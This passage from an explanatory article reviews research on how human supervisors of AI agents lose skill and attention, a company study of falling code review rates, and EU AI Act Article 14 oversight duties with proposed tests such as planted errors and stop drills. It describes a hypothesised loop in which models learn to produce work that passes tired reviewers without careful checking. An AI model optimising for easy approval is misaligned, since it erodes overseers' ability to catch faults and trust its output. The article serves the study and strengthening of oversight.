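The evidence the paper reviews is uneven. Decades of research on automation support the general concern about lost skills and awareness, and developers have described losing touch with code that agents wrote. The paper also cites a study that found less connectivity between brain regions in people who used a language model to write essays. But people who hand over part of the writing would be expected to think less while doing it, so the finding doesn't show that they have lost the ability.

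Randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), which Bodkin and colleagues cite, are more relevant. Developers who used AI while learning a new programming library ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging. This is good evidence that AI can prevent people from acquiring a skill, but it doesn't show whether an experienced operator loses one by supervising tools for a year.

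The paper's most original claim is that a feedback loop could form, though Mitchell and colleagues have not measured it. Tired people approve fluent, confident work too quickly, developers train the next model on those approvals, and the model learns to produce work that is easier to approve without careful checking. This could happen wherever a company treats approval as a sign of quality.

They expect critics to argue that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. The difference is real, but it doesn't rule out learning, since the people Dissanayake and colleagues tested improved after feedback.

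The proposals are useful even if the strong version of the argument turns out to be wrong:

- Employers can track review time, how often people disagree with the agent, and whether they ask for more evidence when the stakes rise.
- People can rotate between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it, and take enforced breaks.
- Regular practice without AI can preserve the skills that people need to judge the results.
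- Someone who benefits from an approval should not be the person who gives it, and nobody should have a target that rewards approving more work.

Mitchell and colleagues compiled these measures from earlier research and added a few of their own, but they have not tested them together. For a small company, rotation may mean that a colleague takes the email queue every other week. A colleague who doesn't know the refund rules will miss errors that the operator would catch, but rotation also allows a comparison. If the colleague catches more planted errors than the operator in the first week and fewer after a month, the queue itself may be wearing people down. For practice, the operator could write one small code change a week by hand.

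The company can repeat the planted-error test every few months, with new errors of similar difficulty, to find out whether supervision is eroding the operator's own ability. With 40 errors per test, even a fall from 28 caught to 20 could be chance, so a steady decline over several tests would be more convincing than one bad result.

### Why a low revert rate proves little

A study of one company seems to suggest the opposite. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed.

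| Measure | Before the goal | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output and the load on each reviewer both doubled, but the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the one or two weeks after an AI-written change. If human reviews had been stopping many serious defects, the decline in reviews should have caused visible problems. The study is therefore decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

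The revert rate is limited evidence of whether the remaining supervision works. A developer reverts a change only after somebody notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change rather than repair it. Revert counts therefore miss silent defects, faults that developers patch, and code that works now but will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not capture defects, incidents or maintainability.

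Reverts fell as a share of pull requests even though reverts per developer rose 1.4 times, because total pull requests rose 1.8 times. Bug fixes rose 2.6 times. The researchers can't tell whether those fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code, a distinction that matters a great deal for judging the supervision.

The four-tool example shows that a revert rate is a poor test of supervision. The coding agent produces two faulty changes a day, and the operator reviews eight of its 20 changes. If the share of faults the operator catches in review halves from 70% to 35%, escaped faults rise from 1.44 to 1.72 a day. If one escaped fault in ten leads to a revert, reverts would rise from about 2.9 to 3.4 in a month of 400 changes, which is too small an increase to distinguish from luck.

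The review figures also don't prove that people had stopped paying attention. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than the others. In open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that human comments per thousand lines fell by more than half between early 2024 and mid-2026, both for code with signs of AI use and for code without. Regular contributors were submitting far more code by then, so the rate would have dropped even if reviewers had written as many comments as before. Neither company records nor public records can replace a measured catch rate.

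### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The company that supplies the system, called the provider, must build measures into it or identify measures for the customer to carry out. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must also separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

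These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, education and credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products such as medical devices. The wording of the duty seems unchanged, since the Commission's *Article 14* page marks passages that the Omnibus amended and marks none in this article.

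Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed and don't depend on when technical standards are ready. High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date generally fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

The operator's four tools probably fall outside these rules, because answering customers and entering invoices are not on the list. A tool that ranked job applicants would be covered. The company using it would then have its own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26* page, including monitoring the system, keeping its logs for at least six months, and giving the overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

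Article 14 lists five things the system must enable its overseers to do. The tests in the last column could provide evidence for each.

| The overseer must be able to | Useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Failure rates by task class; planted errors |
| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | Catch rates for plausible but wrong results |
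| Interpret its output correctly | Explanations of randomly chosen approvals |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Rejected test items traced to the final result |
| Intervene or stop it safely | A timed drill in which the overseer stops a running job |

None of these tests would prove compliance by itself. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, and good results from one customer's staff don't show that the provider designed the system properly. The more formal route is to follow the official technical standards. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that providers who do so will have a presumption of conformity once the EU has published the standards in its Official Journal.

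The contents list of *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft standard on human oversight from the German standards institute DIN, includes clauses on "Testing for automation bias", "Overload and conflict", and reviewing decisions afterwards. DIN accepted comments on the draft until 7 October 2026, so the final requirements may differ.

The duty concerning automation bias will be especially hard to enforce. Providers must make it possible for overseers to be aware of the bias, but a person can know about it and still approve a wrong result. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, also argues that the Act's focus on providers does too little about design and working conditions as causes of the bias. A provider could supply a clear warning about over-reliance, and an employer could then give the overseer 700 decisions to review in a morning. Planting errors among those decisions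 would show the effect of the workload, which a signed statement that the overseer had read the warning would not.
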